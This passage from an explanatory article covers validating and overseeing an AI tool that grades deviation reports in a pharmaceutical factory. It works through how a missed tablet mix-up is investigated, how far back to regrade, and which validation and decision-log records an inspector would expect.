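A wrong output is not necessarily a deviation. Setting A raises 388 false flags a year, and opening a deviation for each would overwhelm the quality unit. The factory approved the tool knowing it would make such errors, so it can count them and act when they exceed a limit. But if both the tool and the specialist miss a critical deviation, the factory should always open a deviation on the tool itself. The PIC/S draft would require a company to record every deviation that occurs while a computerised system is in operation, investigate the significant ones and verify that its corrective actions worked.

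Suppose a pharmacist finds 10 mg tablets in a 5 mg carton. The factory traces the batch to a packing report that read "carton code differs from order". The tool had proposed grading it as minor, and a specialist had accepted. The quality unit opens one deviation for the mix-up and another for the tool. That day, it switches the tool off for packing reports, and specialists grade them by hand.

Next, the factory has to work out when the problem began. If a revised form caused it, the look-back starts on the day the form changed. In this case, the model was already weak in packing when it was tested, so the look-back has to start at launch, eight months earlier. If the date is unknown, the safe starting point is the last day with good evidence that the tool worked.

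The tool has left 160 packing reports unflagged in those eight months. Specialists regrade them without seeing the earlier grades, which takes about 27 hours. They begin with batches that are still in the factory, then check those in pharmacies, where a missed fault could mean a recall. Regrading all 1,037 of the site's unflagged reports would take 173 hours, so the factory could start with a sample from the other areas and extend the look-back if the same weakness appears there. A newer model can help decide which reports to read first, but the factory should not use it to rule any out, since it may have the same weakness. The Qualified Person needs to know about every certified batch whose deviation has been regraded as more severe.

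"Model error" is no better as a root cause than "human error". The investigation should ask why the company approved the tool for packing despite its weak test result there, and why the specialist thought the proposal reasonable. A useful corrective action might be a fixed rule that compares the carton code with the order and raises the grade if they differ. To check that the rule works, the factory can run new packing reports through the tool, including some that describe a mix-up in unfamiliar words.

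### What an inspector would ask for

At the Basel workshop that Busse and colleagues describe, participants expected inspectors to want the standard validation documents for any computerised system, plus a thorough risk assessment and clear procedures for using the AI. For predictive models, they also suggested a model registry, a catalogue that tracks each version and its performance. Taken together with the two EU drafts, this suggests that the invented factory should have the following ready:

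- the intended use, the risk assessment and the reasons for classing the use as critical or not
- the test plan, the test data and all results, including failed attempts
- a history of versions and changes, with the reason whenever the company decided not to retest
- the monitoring results, the alarms and what staff did about them
- the log of individual outputs and the decisions people made on them
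- training records for the reviewers and evidence that they perform consistently
- periodic reviews, and every deviation opened on the tool, with its look-back
- the supplier's contract, the audit or assessment, and all notices of changes
- the procedure for working without the tool, and the date staff last practised it

The times recorded in the decision log matter. The review that FDA demanded in the Purolea letter has to happen before anyone acts on the AI's output, according to remarks by the acting head of the agency's drug centre quoted in National Law Review. A log showing that the specialist gave approval an hour after the warehouse lifted the hold would count against the company. According to the same article, FDA has not explained how thorough the review must be.

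An inspector may also ask what the specialist saw when she graded a particular deviation the previous year. With a static classifier, the factory can rerun the saved text through the archived version. Once a supplier has retired a hosted model, nobody can repeat the run, so the saved text and output are the only evidence.
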